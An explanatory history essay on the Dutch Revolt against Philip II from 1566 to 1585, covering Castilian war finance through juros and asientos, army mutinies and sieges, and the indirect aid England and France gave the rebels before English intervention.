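# England, France and the Dutch Revolt against Philip II of Spain

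## Philip II's monarchy, its money and its neighbours in the 1560s

The Dutch Revolt was a rebellion in the Low Countries, roughly today's Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, against their ruler Philip II of Spain. It began in 1566 and produced a new state, the Dutch Republic, with which Spain signed a twelve-year truce in 1609. England from 1585 and France in the 1590s sent the rebels money and soldiers and went to war with Philip themselves. Philip was the strongest ruler in Europe. His yearly revenue was about seven times that of Elizabeth I of England, according to Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2021), in *Asientos as sinews of war in the composite superpower*. He failed to put down the revolt partly for military reasons and partly for financial ones, including the difficulty of getting money from the places that had it to his army.

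### Many realms and one paymaster

Philip inherited his monarchy from his father, the emperor Charles V, who had ruled Spain, the Low Countries, much of Italy and the Holy Roman Empire in Germany. Charles gave up his thrones in 1556 and divided his lands between his brother Ferdinand, who took the Empire, and Philip, who took Spain, the Low Countries, Naples, Sicily, Milan and the Spanish conquests in America. Philip later added the Philippines (1571) and Portugal with its trading empire (1580).

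Historians call this a composite monarchy, meaning several countries that shared a ruler and little else. Each kept its own laws, taxes and customs. Even inside Spain, the union of the crowns of Castile and Aragon in 1479 had left the laws and taxes of both largely unchanged. Philip had to raise money in each realm separately, on the terms that its customs allowed. No central office collected his income from all of them and sent it where he needed it.

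In practice the Castilian treasury paid for most of Philip's wars, though other territories and allies contributed to particular campaigns. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, put Castile's share of Spain's population at up to 83 percent. Castile also had sole control of the American conquests, and so of their silver.

Flanders, the province whose name Spaniards often used for the whole of the Low Countries, was perhaps the most prosperous region in Europe, and Antwerp was one of the continent's great markets for goods and credit. Even so, the Low Countries did not pay for their own garrison once the revolt began. The taxes Philip could collect there fell far short of what he spent there, and Castile made up the difference.

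The seventeen provinces of the Low Countries were heavily urban and used to running their own affairs. Their towns and nobles held privileges, written rights that limited what a prince could demand, and defended them against Catholic rulers as readily as against any others. Calvinism, the strict form of Protestantism that had spread from Geneva, was gaining followers. Philip responded by creating new bishoprics under central control and intensifying the work of the Inquisition, the church's courts against heresy. Lives and Letters' *The Dutch Revolt* recounts that many people who had no wish to become Protestants saw these measures as an attack on local rights and began to sympathise with the Protestants whom the courts pursued. Most of those who later fought Philip were not converts, even in the northern provinces. Philip was also far away, as he had left the Low Countries in 1559 and never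 went back.

### How Castile raised its money

Some of Castile's taxes needed the consent of the Cortes, an assembly of representatives from eighteen major cities. These taxes, which included direct taxes and the *alcabalas* (sales taxes), brought in 43 percent of the Crown's revenue between 1555 and 1596. Many were fixed sums, and prices rose throughout the century, so the king had to keep asking for increases just to maintain their real value. The Cortes could bargain, attach conditions or go on debating until he offered something in return, but it had little say over how he spent the money.

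The Crown took a fifth of all silver shipped home from America, and the Cortes had no control over this income. Silver supplied a quarter of royal revenue by 1596, but the amount was erratic because the yield of the mines varied and storms or enemy ships could delay the fleet. In some years it came to 40 percent of the Crown's income, and in others almost none arrived.

Castile was at peace for a total of six months in Philip's 42-year reign, and military campaigns could not wait for the next fleet or session of the Cortes. So the king borrowed, in two ways.

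A *juro* was a long-term bond that paid its holder a yearly income, typically around 7 percent, from one named tax, such as the sales taxes of Seville. Many Castilian nobles and townspeople held them. Juros were fairly safe because a tax backed them, and Philip never defaulted on one. With few exceptions, the Crown could issue juros only against revenue that the Cortes had classed as "ordinary", which excluded silver. The cities in the Cortes therefore had some control over the king's long-term borrowing as well as his taxes.

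An *asiento* was a short-term contract with a banker, backed by the king's general credit, that often included delivery of the money abroad. It was quick to arrange but cost more. Drelichman and Voth studied 416 of these contracts and found that the banker's median gross return was 14 percent, which includes his charges for transport and currency exchange and compensation for the risk of late payment.

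Philip relied on asientos to even out his income because, as Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* explains, the alternatives were impractical. He could not sell juros fast enough. Depositing silver with foreign bankers in good years and drawing on it in bad ones was risky, because bankers sometimes failed to return royal deposits and he had no easy way to pursue them across borders. When a king could no longer pay his asientos, he suspended payment and bargained with the bankers, usually turning the short-term debt into juros. Philip did this in 1557 and 1560, soon after his accession, and again in 1575 and 1596.

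The first of these settlements was not completed until 1566, and lending resumed in earnest only then. The revolt broke out in the same year. The Crown was already heavily indebted. It had about 25 million ducats of juros outstanding in 1565, and the interest came to 1.9 million in 1566, while revenue averaged about 5.2 million a year between 1566 and 1574. Historians disagree about how much debt a monarchy of this kind could bear.

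### Why an army abroad needed bankers

Even after the Cortes had voted the taxes and the fleet had come in, the money was still in Castile, scattered among towns and tax offices and counted in Castilian currency. The soldiers were a thousand kilometres away and wanted gold coin every month. The Crown had no officials who could gather the money, change it into gold and deliver it to them each month.

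A contract of April 1591 shows the steps, and although it is later than the years at issue here, it is unusually well documented. Tomás Fiesco, a Genoese banker, agreed to deliver 300,000 *escudos*, the gold coins used to pay professional soldiers, to the army's paymasters. He had to deliver at least two-thirds of the sum in Antwerp, Dunkirk, Lille or Namur. He could deliver the rest there too, or in towns on or near the Spanish Road, the route troops marched from Milan to the Low Countries. After a first transfer in April, the money was to arrive in nearly equal monthly instalments until January 1592.

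The Crown owed Fiesco 340,000 ducats in return, and he had to collect most of it himself. The contract runs to 24 pages. Less than two pages cover the deliveries to the army, and nearly all the rest concerns repayment: which taxes Fiesco could claim, which others he could turn to if the first were already pledged, and what help he could get from judges. One instalment, with the interest, came from the sale of royal offices and vacant land. Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley traced it in the royal accounts to 87 payments from all over Castile, half of them of 150 ducats or less. Another part depended on the silver fleet, which did not arrive on time in 1591.

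Historians disagree about whether an asiento was mainly a loan. Drelichman and Voth treat the contracts mainly as loans, and they calculate that actual lending made up some 80 percent of the sums named in them. Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley regard the loan as almost a by-product. In their view the banker was the king's fiscal agent, who turned hundreds of small and uncertain receipts in Castile into a steady flow of coin abroad and charged about 1 percent a month for the credit. They also reject Drelichman and Voth's later account of the Fiesco contract, in which the king could defer payment at a very high rate of interest, and they find no such clause in the text. The dispute matters less for the war than for the history of sovereign debt, because on either reading the army could not do without the bankers.

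Commanders in the Low Countries also signed their own asientos with local merchants when they ran short of money, as Yago Soriano shows from the army paymasters' accounts in *Negociación, guerra y “asientos”*. These contracts were smaller than those made in Madrid, but Castile still had to repay them, so the merchants protected themselves. In a contract for 100,000 ducats in February 1591, the Maluenda firm promised part of the money at once and held back more than 40,000 ducats until ten days after a letter confirmed that Spain had honoured the deal. It paid the last sixth in woollen cloth and silk. Problems with the king's credit in Madrid could therefore soon cause hardship for a garrison in Brabant.

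### Ducats, florins and pounds

Spanish accounts are in ducats, Dutch ones in florins (also called guilders) and English ones in pounds. The ducat was by now a unit of account worth 375 *maravedís*, no longer a coin. In the spring of 1591 it exchanged in Antwerp for about 105 groats, according to market rates reproduced by Alvarez-Nogal and Chamley. At 40 groats to the florin, that made a ducat worth about 2.6 florins. A common rounding for the later sixteenth century is two florins to the ducat and four ducats to the pound sterling. At these rates a pound was worth eight to ten florins, and Philip's revenue of about 5.2 million ducats a year comes to about £1.3 million. Rates moved from one fair to the next, and each of these conversions could be off by about a fifth or more.

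Wages show the scale of these sums. An unskilled labourer in Castile earned a little over a ducat a week around 1590, and a soldier in the fleet that Philip sent against England in 1588 earned four ducats a month. At the soldier's rate, ten thousand men cost 480,000 ducats a year in pay alone, nearly a tenth of the Crown's income at the start of the revolt. Bread, powder and horses were extra.

### England's two fears

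England's tie to the Low Countries was mainly commercial. Its chief export was woollen cloth, the Merchant Adventurers company had a monopoly on selling it in the Low Countries, and Antwerp was the main market. Either side could hurt the other by disrupting this trade, but it would suffer too. In 1563 the government of the Low Countries placed an embargo on English shipping to force concessions from Elizabeth, but Antwerp's merchants suffered so much that they pressed successfully for its end.

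England's strategic tie to the Habsburgs, Philip's family, was older and less comfortable. For generations English rulers had kept on good terms with them as a counterweight to France. The last product of that policy was Philip's marriage to Mary I of England, Elizabeth's half-sister. The marriage drew England into his war with France, which captured Calais, England's last foothold on the continent, in January 1558. France now held the whole southern shore of the Channel. If it had gone on to take Flanders and the ports beyond, one hostile crown would have controlled the coast facing England from Brittany to the mouth of the Rhine, along with the market for English cloth. Philip also worried about French power. When Elizabeth came to the throne in November 1558, he accepted her even though she was Protestant, because the Catholic alternative was Mary, Queen of Scots, whose husband was heir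 to the French crown.

A Habsburg prince in Brussels was thus useful to England, so long as he had no great army with him. A large Spanish force within a day's sail of Kent was a threat, especially under a king whose ambassadors in London were encouraging Catholic discontent. The historian Simon Adams, in Gale's *Tudor England's Relations with Spain, the Holy Roman Empire*, holds that the wish to deprive Philip of his most convenient base for an invasion became the strongest argument for aiding the Dutch rebels. Some of Philip's ministers thought they had to restore order in the Low Countries before they could deal with England, while others believed the provinces would never be quiet as long as England could stir them up.

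Elizabeth feared that if she did nothing, Spain might crush the provinces and keep its army there, but that if she helped to drive Spain out, France might take over. Something like the old arrangement suited her best, with Philip as sovereign, local nobles and towns in charge, and few Spanish soldiers. Much of the apparent indecision in her later policy makes sense as an attempt to reach that outcome, which neither Philip nor, in the end, the rebels would accept.

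### France out of action

France was the only kingdom in western Europe large enough to challenge Philip on its own, but in the 1560s it fell into civil war. Henry II, who had made peace with Spain in 1559, died that summer from a jousting wound and left young sons and a divided court. In 1562 fighting broke out between Catholics and Huguenots, the French Protestants. These French Wars of Religion continued on and off for 36 years. A French king who could not control his own cities was too weak to make war on Spain, and any move to help Protestants abroad risked provoking his Catholic subjects. Philip could therefore send his best troops north without much fear of a French attack on the way.

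In 1562 Elizabeth sent troops to France to hold Le Havre for the Huguenots, hoping to exchange the port for Calais. The French factions made peace, turned on her garrison, and recovered the town in 1563. After that she preferred to pay others to fight, and the usual plan was to hire German soldiers for the Huguenots. But the Elector Palatine, the German prince keenest to help, had no money, and the richer Lutheran princes disliked intervening abroad. According to Adams's essay for Gale, at each new crisis Elizabeth put up a nominal sum and tried to persuade the Lutherans to add to it. By the middle of her reign she openly doubted that the Germans were of any use as allies.

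Political scientists use the term *sponsor* for a power that pays or arms another party to fight its rival, as Elizabeth did when she hired Germans for the Huguenots, and *proxy* for the party that does the fighting, usually for its own reasons. They use *balancing* for acting, alone or with others, to stop one power from dominating the rest, which was the purpose of England's long friendship with the Habsburgs against France. *Diversion* is their term for when a power moves money and troops from one war to another because it has a new enemy or aim. Philip was exposed to diversion from the start, since the Castilian treasury that would have to pay for an army in the Low Countries was also paying for galleys against the Ottoman Empire in the Mediterranean.

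## The first ten years of revolt, 1566–1576

In August 1566 crowds of Calvinists broke into churches across the Low Countries and smashed statues and altars, which they regarded as idols. The government in Brussels had restored order by the following spring, but Philip had already decided to send an army. The Duke of Alba, his most experienced general, marched it north from Italy in 1567. Alba's troops became the core of the Army of Flanders, the standing force that the Spanish crown kept in the Low Countries. Spaniards were a minority of its soldiers. Fagel (2021), in *Protagonists of War*, puts the Spanish contingent at rarely much more than 10,000 men, in a royal army that could exceed 60,000. Most of the others were Germans or Walloons, French-speakers from the southern provinces.

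Alba executed the counts of Egmont and Horne, two of the country's leading nobles, and persecuted Protestants so harshly that many fled abroad. His soldiers lodged mostly in private houses, and no foreign army had ever stayed in the country so long. William of Orange, another great nobleman, escaped to his family's lands in Germany and looked for allies. He had been asking about German troops since January 1566. Parker's *Why Did the Dutch Revolt Last Eighty Years?* describes how Orange tried from the beginning to involve foreign powers, either as mediators or as enemies who would divert Philip's resources. In 1568 Orange and his brother Louis of Nassau invaded with hired soldiers. Alba beat them both, and neither the emperor nor the German princes came to their aid.

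### Pay ships and pirates

At the end of 1568 Spanish ships carrying coin for Alba's troops took shelter in English ports, and Elizabeth seized the money, by one estimate 160,000 ducats. Her pretext was a Spanish attack in Mexico on the fleet of John Hawkins, an English slave trader. The coin belonged to Genoese bankers until they delivered it in Antwerp, so she could claim to be borrowing it from them. Alba retaliated by seizing English goods, and trade between the two countries suffered for years. The rebellion had almost collapsed by then, and Elizabeth was probably trying to weaken the army across the Channel, whose pay she could stop without fighting because she held ports on the sea route.

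The rebels who remained active were at sea. Louis had assembled a small fleet in 1568, and when his invasion failed, its crews had no harbour of their own and turned to piracy. They called themselves the Sea Beggars, after a royal councillor's insult to Philip's opponents in 1566. Orange could not afford to pay them properly, but he gave them letters of marque, licences to attack enemy ships, and they lived on what they captured. An encyclopedia article, *Sea Beggars*, puts the fleet at about thirty ships in spring 1571, operating from the German port of Emden and from English Channel ports where Calvinist exiles had settled.

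The Sea Beggars' attacks on shipping eventually annoyed their English hosts as well, so on 1 March 1572 Elizabeth closed her harbours to them. According to Historisch Museum Den Briel's *The Taking of Brielle on 1 April 1572*, they set out for northern Germany, changed course to avoid a storm, and anchored off Brielle, a small port at the mouth of the Maas. Moore, in *The Seizure of Brill by the Sea Beggars*, counts some twenty-six ships and reports that many of the richer citizens fled with their valuables. The Beggars took the town, so Elizabeth's decision to expel them led to Orange's first foothold in Holland.

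Over the next few months Flushing, Enkhuizen, Haarlem and most other towns in Holland and Zeeland, the two provinces on the north-west coast, went over to Orange. Few did so with enthusiasm. Often a small group let the Beggars in, and zealous Protestants then took over the churches against the wishes of a Catholic majority. The fighting that followed was a civil war as well as a revolt against Philip.

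### Foreign help in 1572

Orange wanted to take Brabant and Flanders, the rich provinces of the south, and he expected the French to help him. He had not planned to base himself in Holland. In May Louis captured Mons, near the French border, with a force that included Huguenots. Alba largely ignored Holland for the time being and moved his troops south to besiege the town. The Spaniards defeated a Huguenot relief army on 17 July, according to Rebels or Beggars' *Timeline*.

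The Huguenot leader Coligny was still urging King Charles IX of France to go to war with Spain. On St Bartholomew's Day, 24 August, Catholics in Paris murdered Coligny and began a massacre of Huguenots that spread to other cities. The massacre ended any prospect of French help. Orange, who had placed all his hopes in France, wrote to his brother John that God had taken away any hope they might have put in men. Mons surrendered in September, and Orange withdrew to Holland, the only province still loyal to him, where he expected to die.

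Elizabeth unofficially sent perhaps 1,200 men in April and May 1572, then withdrew them. The Flemish and Walloon refugee churches in England gave less, but Parker finds their support steadier, since their letters are full of details about the men and money they sent. Scotland's government also contributed substantially. Anabaptists, the Protestant group that Philip's officials had persecuted most, gave Orange money for his army in July 1572, although he had executed Anabaptists himself in the 1560s.

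None of this came close to matching Philip's army, and no ruler would admit to being at war with him. Lives and Letters' *England's open support* recounts that Elizabeth refused the rebels' offer of sovereignty over their provinces in 1575 and cited the refusal to Philip as evidence of her neutrality. Her loans came later. The rebels therefore had to survive these years mainly by their own efforts, helped by Spanish mistakes.

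### Massacre as a policy

Alba wanted to end the revolt quickly and thought a few terrible examples would do it. In October 1572 he let his soldiers sack Mechelen, a city in Brabant that had surrendered unconditionally, and the other rebel towns in the south soon made their peace. In November his troops sacked Zutphen, and every stronghold in the north-east gave in. At the beginning of December they killed almost the whole population of Naarden, a small town in Holland.

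This third massacre, at Naarden, nearly worked too. The next day three magistrates from Haarlem arrived to offer their town's surrender, but the Spanish commander insisted that it be unconditional. After Naarden nobody in Haarlem would accept that, and the town held out until July 1573, when it surrendered on a promise that the citizens' lives would be spared. Alba nevertheless executed about twenty of them and most of the garrison.

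Afterwards no other town in Holland negotiated a settlement. The people of Leiden went hungry in 1574 rather than open their gates, and in 1575 the people of Oudewater set fire to their own town to keep the Spaniards from taking it intact. Catholics had at first tried to avoid taking sides, but they now feared the royal army as much as the Calvinists did, and Parker regards this as the main reason they stood by Orange.

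A town would still surrender if it trusted the terms and had no hope of relief, as Zierikzee in Zeeland did in July 1576. Colonel Cristóbal de Mondragón, who took the town, let the garrison march out with its weapons and freed two Protestant ministers against his superiors' wishes. He had first demanded 400,000 florins from the citizens but settled for 200,000, which they then got reduced to 100,000. If Alba had offered similar terms at Haarlem in December 1572, he might have taken the town in a day.

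### Twenty-four towns and the water

Orange held a tiny territory. Parker counts about twenty towns in 1574, with a combined population of 75,000. They did not include Amsterdam, the largest town in Holland. Luis de Requesens, who replaced Alba late in 1573, put the number of rebel towns at 24. He told Philip in October 1574 that there was not enough time or money in the world to take them all by force if each siege lasted as long as the previous ones.

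His reasoning is easy to check. Parker says the siege of Mons took six months, Haarlem eight and Zierikzee nine. (The dates in Rebels or Beggars would make Mons only about four months.) At an average of seven or eight months, 24 sieges one after another would have taken about fifteen years. The army cost an estimated 1.2 million florins a month, so the total would have been around 200 million florins. Even a single year cost between 5.5 and 7.2 million ducats at the exchange rates of the time, more than Castile's average yearly revenue of 5.2 million. The monthly estimate may be somewhat high, because it was for an army of over 80,000 men on paper and many companies were below strength. On the other hand, the total assumes that captured towns stayed captured, and the rebels were free to take another town while the field army besieged one.

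Few of these towns had modern fortifications, and their main protection was water. Much of Holland lay below sea level behind dikes. At Alkmaar in 1573 and Leiden in 1574, the rebels cut the dikes and flooded the fields so that the Spanish infantry could not assault the walls. Deep channels separated the islands of Zeeland from the mainland.

The rebels also controlled the sea around them. Between 1572 and 1574 they destroyed the Brussels government's war fleet in a series of battles. They did not win all of these, but they held the main shipyards and the naval arsenal at Veere, and Philip could not get new ships through from Spain, so his side could not replace the ships it lost. Supplies, recruits and the profits of trade kept arriving from abroad. In 1574, 989 Dutch ships passed through the Danish Sound on their way out of the Baltic, although by 1576 the number had fallen to 763.

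Spanish soldiers could overcome these obstacles, but only slowly and with heavy losses, as the Zeeland campaign of 1575–76 shows. In June 1575 Mondragón's men waded to the island of Fijnaart at low tide, in their shirts and shoes, with small bags of gunpowder round their necks and mud up to their waists. In September royal troops crossed in the same way to the island of Duiveland, and then to Schouwen, where Zierikzee lay. This cut the rebels' territory in two. Before the royal troops could besiege Zierikzee, they had to storm the small fort of Bommenede. Requesens reported that they had killed 700 defenders there, and that some of his Spanish companies had only three or four unwounded men left.

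Relief fleets twice broke through to Zierikzee with food. Mondragón then closed the harbour with poles, cables and chains. In May 1576 the rebel admiral Louis de Boisot attacked with more than 150 ships, but his ship capsized and he drowned with about 400 men. The town surrendered on 2 July.

Antwerp had much the same natural defences as the Holland towns, and it fell in 1585 after a year's siege, so Parker concludes that the towns of Holland and Zeeland would also have fallen eventually. The siege of Haarlem had already given Orange valuable time. Schrijver notes in *The Siege of Haarlem* that governments across Europe, especially in London, followed that siege anxiously because the balance of power was at stake.

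Philip could have saved money by compromising. Orange's terms, set out in February 1573, were freedom to practise the reformed religion and the return of the country's old privileges. His side repeated them at peace talks in Breda in 1575. But Philip had already instructed Requesens not to give way at all on the Catholic Church's monopoly or on his own sovereignty, so the war went on.

### The Ottoman claim on the same money

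Philip was fighting the Ottoman Empire for control of the western Mediterranean throughout these years. His fleet and those of his allies beat the Turks at Lepanto in 1571, and he captured Tunis in 1573 but lost it to the Ottomans in 1574. Defending Spain and Italy required keeping 150 galleys permanently manned. Several times between 1572 and 1576 his advisers had to choose between the Mediterranean and the Low Countries, and they almost always chose the Mediterranean, where an enemy fleet could reach Spain itself.

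By pursuing his own war against Spain, the Sultan did more for the rebels in these years than any Christian ruler. Orange exchanged envoys with him in 1574 to coordinate their attacks. When news arrived that the Ottomans had captured La Goleta, the fortress guarding Tunis, Sancho Dávila, the Spanish commander of the Antwerp citadel, complained that people in the Low Countries were celebrating in public.

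It is harder to judge how much difference this made. Drelichman and Voth find that the two wars together cost more than the Crown's available revenue. Parker thinks Philip might not have been able to pay for the Army of Flanders even without the Ottoman war, but he is confident that the Mediterranean war hastened the financial collapse of 1575. The army's estimated cost supports his caution, since it alone was about as large as Castile's whole income.

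### The default of 1575

In 1574 Philip asked the Cortes to triple the sales taxes. The cities stalled, and silver shipments were poor in those years. In September 1575 he suspended payment on his asientos. He owed his bankers 14.6 million ducats, at least two years' revenue. Negotiations lasted until December 1577, when he converted the debt into juros at low interest. According to Drelichman and Voth, the bankers recovered 62 percent on average and lent him another five million ducats as part of the settlement.

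They attribute the default to a temporary shortage of cash. In their account, the Cortes did agree in 1575 to double the sales taxes, but too late to prevent the suspension. *Philip II Against the Cortes and the Credit Freeze of 1575-1577* (2016) instead presents the suspension as a deliberate strategy aimed at the cities. The Genoese bankers also borrowed within Castile, so when the king stopped paying them, credit froze throughout the kingdom. Trade fairs stopped and banks failed, while the king protected the Genoese from their own creditors. The cities suffered until they accepted the doubled tax, which allowed Philip to issue more juros to pay off the bankers.

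If this second interpretation is right, Philip won his dispute in Castile but weakened his army in the Low Countries by doing so. The Genoese stopped delivering coin to Antwerp during the suspension, and no other bankers could replace them. The soldiers outside Zierikzee were largely unpaid through the winter of 1575–76.

### How a mutiny worked

*Military Rebellion and Reason of State* (Kattenberg 2016) counts at least 45 mutinies in the Army of Flanders between 1572 and 1607. Historians often compare them to labour strikes. The soldiers occupied a town or village and elected a leader, the *electo*, with a council to advise him. They took money and food from the surrounding country and refused their officers' orders until they received their back pay. They had sworn on enlisting not to mutiny over wages, so a commander who gave in was rewarding men who had broken their oath. But he could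 hardly fight the Dutch rebels without them, so he usually negotiated.

Kattenberg describes a late case in which unpaid troops gathered in the village of Hamont around Christmas 1599 and turned away the government's envoys. In March 1600 they agreed to move to Diest, a small town in Brabant, and stay there on a daily allowance until they received their full wages. The allowance, called *sustento*, was 14 stuivers (0.7 florins) for a foot soldier and twice that for a cavalryman. With about 2,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry, this came to about 84,000 florins a month for men who did not have to obey orders. But they promised to defend Diest against the Dutch, and that July their commanders persuaded some of them to fight for the king at Nieuwpoort.

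Commanders relied on this system of allowances mainly from the 1590s and were less prepared in the 1570s. On 14 April 1574 the royal army destroyed an invading force under Louis of Nassau at Mookerheyde, where Louis died. Within hours the victorious Spanish infantry mutinied over its pay and marched on Antwerp. Requesens offered his own silver and jewels, but satisfying the soldiers took two months and money from Antwerp's citizens. By then many foreign merchants, from whom Requesens himself borrowed, were leaving the city. He blamed the loss of the Low Countries on soldiers born in Valladolid and Toledo rather than on Orange, saying the soldiers had driven money out of Antwerp and ruined the government's credit.

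Parker also credits the mutinies with saving Alkmaar in 1573 and Leiden in 1574, and with the recovery of Zierikzee in 1576, soon after the Spaniards had taken it.

### The sack of Antwerp and the union of the provinces

Requesens died suddenly in March 1576, and Philip had no successor ready. The Council of State, a body of royal advisers in Brussels dominated by local nobles, took over the government. When Zierikzee surrendered in July, the troops who had besieged it mutinied and marched south. On 25 July they seized Aalst, in Flanders, a province that had stayed loyal to the king. The citizens of Brussels rose up in anger, and the Council outlawed the mutineers and let the States of Brabant, the province's assembly, raise troops against them.

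In early September soldiers of the States of Brabant arrested the members of the Council, and the States summoned the States General, the assembly of delegates from the provinces, without the king's permission. On 22 September a decree extended the outlawry of the mutineers to all Spanish troops. Those troops now held a few citadels and towns in a country that had turned against them, and on 20 October they sacked Maastricht.

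The States General's soldiers entered Antwerp in early November and dug trenches facing the citadel, which Dávila still held. The mutineers from Aalst marched to join him. On 4 November they and the garrison stormed the city and plundered it for days.

Most modern accounts treat the sack as a mutiny that got out of hand. Fagel argues that it was a battle that Dávila and the royal councillor Gerónimo de Roda chose to start. Two days later Roda described it to Philip as a victory and asked him to reward the commanders. Both Roda and Dávila wanted to justify themselves, yet neither tried to blame the mutineers, who would have been an easy excuse, so Fagel's case for a deliberate attack is strong. Lack of pay therefore does not by itself explain the sack. The mutiny had destroyed royal authority in the loyal provinces, and the commanders attacked because they expected a siege. The soldiers, who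 had long gone unpaid, also saw a chance to collect their wages from the richest city in the Low Countries.

Delegates from Holland, Zeeland and most of the other provinces were already negotiating in Ghent. On 8 November, four days after the attack, they signed the Pacification of Ghent, a treaty to drive out the Spanish troops, suspend the laws against heresy and leave the religious question for the States General to settle later. Catholics who had stayed loyal to Philip for ten years now joined Orange against the king's army, though many still regarded Philip as their rightful ruler and disliked Calvinism.

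## Indirect aid and the decision to intervene, 1577–1585

The Pacification of Ghent came close to the settlement Elizabeth wanted, with the provinces united, the Spanish troops on their way out and Philip still sovereign. To preserve it, she urged Philip to make Orange his governor-general, an idea that Adams, in his essay for Gale, considers attractive but utopian. But Philip had already sent his half-brother, Don John of Austria. Don John accepted the Pacification in February 1577 and sent the Spanish troops away, but in July he seized the citadel of Namur and called them back. That month Elizabeth posted William Davison to the Low Countries, officially as her agent to Don John but in practice to Orange.

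### Loans, a German army and a French prince

Elizabeth began by lending the States General about £20,000 around the end of 1576. She later promised to support a loan of £100,000, mostly by guaranteeing what they could borrow elsewhere. In January 1578 the royal army routed the States' troops at Gembloux, near Namur. Elizabeth had talked of sending English soldiers, but after the defeat she chose to hire John Casimir, the Calvinist brother of the Elector Palatine, for about £40,000.

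Casimir arrived that summer with more than 10,000 men, whom the States could not afford to keep. In October he went to Ghent and joined the militant Calvinists who had taken over the city and were fighting their Catholic neighbours. The Catholic nobles of the Walloon provinces had allied with Orange to get rid of Spanish soldiers, and now a foreign Protestant army was helping to suppress their church. In January 1579 several of these provinces formed the Union of Arras, which made peace with Philip a few months later. The northern provinces and many towns of Flanders and Brabant continued the war under a rival Union of Utrecht. The quarrel over religion would probably have split the country anyway, but Casimir made it worse. He left early in 1579 without having fought a major battle against Philip's army.

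By then Elizabeth was also working through Francis, Duke of Anjou, the younger brother and heir of Henry III of France. Orange wanted a prince who could bring French troops. Elizabeth hoped to use those troops without letting the French crown acquire the provinces, and she negotiated for years to marry Anjou, which would have given her some hold over him. In 1580 the States General agreed to make Anjou their ruler, and in July 1581 they formally renounced Philip. Elizabeth contributed about £60,000 to Anjou's campaigns.

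The Duke of Anjou reached Antwerp from England in February 1582 and became Duke of Brabant. The States gave him too little money to pay his army and too little authority to satisfy him, so in January 1583 he tried to seize the main towns by force. His men took Dunkirk, but the citizens of Antwerp fought them in the streets and killed many hundreds. Anjou withdrew to France that summer.

These are round figures, but if they are roughly right, Elizabeth spent some £120,000 through other people in six years, about what the Army of Flanders had cost in one month of 1574. This was too little money to control Casimir, who wanted to fight for Calvinism, or Anjou, who wanted a country to rule. Each man damaged the alliance between Catholics and Protestants on which her preferred settlement depended.

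### Parma's reconquest

Philip's position had meanwhile improved. The settlement of December 1577 had restored his credit. He agreed a truce with the Ottoman Sultan in 1578 and renewed it in the following years, which ended the large naval campaigns in the Mediterranean and freed money for the Netherlands. Not all of that money went there at once, because he conquered Portugal in 1580. That conquest greatly enlarged his navy, as Lives and Letters points out, and gave him the means to attack England by sea.

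Don John died in October 1578, and Alexander Farnese, Prince of Parma, took over the army. Parma was a better general than his predecessors and a more patient negotiator. He won back the Walloon nobles by promising to send foreign troops away, and later persuaded them to let the troops return. He took Maastricht in 1579, Tournai in 1581 and Dunkirk in 1583. His preferred method, much like Mondragón's at Zierikzee, was to cut off a town's supplies and then offer terms it could accept, usually a pardon for the citizens and time for Protestants to sell their property and leave.

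In August and September 1584, Dendermonde, Vilvoorde and Ghent surrendered to Parma in turn. The *Preface* (1916) to the Calendar of State Papers Foreign, which introduces the English government's papers from those months, emphasises how little support he had from Spain. His men were sick and hungry, and the surrounding country could no longer feed them. Brussels surrendered in March 1585 and Mechelen in July.

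The siege of Antwerp had begun in the summer of 1584. The city had plenty of men and food, and the States did not believe that anyone could close a river as wide as the Scheldt. Parma built forts along both banks and then closed the river between them with a bridge of piles and boats. Gianibelli, an Italian engineer working for Antwerp, sent burning ships packed with explosives against it. One blew a gap in the bridge and killed two of Parma's chief commanders, but the States' fleet failed to take advantage.

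The city's other hope was that the rebels could cut the Kouwenstein dyke, which kept the floodwater out of the low ground north of Antwerp. Boats could then sail over the fields and bypass the bridge. Orange had wanted to pierce the dyke before Parma could occupy it. On the night of 25 May 1585 Dutch, English and Scottish troops landed on it from flat-bottomed boats and captured a fort. Two of their leaders left for Antwerp, apparently sure of success, but Parma's men then drove the attackers back with heavy losses.

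### Two deaths and the treaty of Joinville

Anjou died in June 1584. A month later a Catholic assassin, hoping for the reward Philip had offered, shot William of Orange at Delft. According to a contemporary account transcribed by Lives and Letters, the enemy immediately approached several towns and offered them whatever they asked, but none would listen. Orange's son Maurice was only sixteen, and the provinces had no other leader they all trusted.

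Anjou had posed some danger to England, but his death created a greater one in France. Henry III had no children, so Henry of Navarre, a Huguenot, became heir to the throne. The Duke of Guise and other Catholic nobles formed the Catholic League to stop him from succeeding. By the treaty of Joinville, in December 1584, Philip promised the League 50,000 escudos a month, and both sides agreed to stamp out Protestantism in France and the Low Countries. Philip was now sponsoring a proxy himself, and his payments could keep Henry III too busy at home to help the Dutch.

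The States had meanwhile offered Henry III the sovereignty. Elizabeth disliked the idea of a French king ruling the whole coast, but on balance she encouraged him to accept, because it might lead to war between France and Spain. Her secretary of state, Francis Walsingham, complained that England would neither help the provinces nor let anyone else do so. Philip's ambassador in Paris demanded that Henry hand over the Dutch envoys as rebels. Henry angrily refused, but in March 1585 he told the envoys that his own kingdom was too unstable for him to accept their offer. He suggested that he and Elizabeth jointly ask Philip for mercy. Elizabeth could no longer hope that France would fight in her place.

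### The council's arguments

Elizabeth's councillors had been debating intervention since the previous autumn. Sir Walter Mildmay, the chancellor of the exchequer, wrote out his thoughts without reaching a decision. He thought that if England did nothing, Philip would subdue the provinces and be far better placed to attack it. But he was reluctant to help subjects against their king, and he feared that if the Queen later had to abandon the Dutch, they would be worse off than if she had never helped them.

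Most of the case for action concerned what Philip would do next. Another contemporary paper, transcribed by Lives and Letters, states as certain that Philip had long intended to make war on England and was only waiting for France and the Low Countries to be quiet. Roger Williams, a Welsh soldier serving in the Low Countries, doubted that Philip could do England much harm without Dutch shipping. If both were right, England had to fight while Holland and Zeeland still had their ports and fleets. In 1584 the councillors concluded that it was better to help the Dutch than to let the King of Spain "grow to the full height of his designs", but that England should offer aid only if the Dutch negotiations with France failed.

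The legal objection remained, since Elizabeth had Catholic subjects who might look for a foreign protector. Her vice-chamberlain, Sir Christopher Hatton, tried to answer it by arguing that the commercial treaty of the 1490s bound the English crown to the States of the provinces as well as to their prince. He added that Philip held the provinces as a vassal of the Holy Roman Empire and so could not do as he pleased with them. The Calendar of State Papers Foreign's *Treaty Papers* (1916) lists Hatton's note among the papers for the negotiation, which suggests that the ministers wanted a justification they could use in public.

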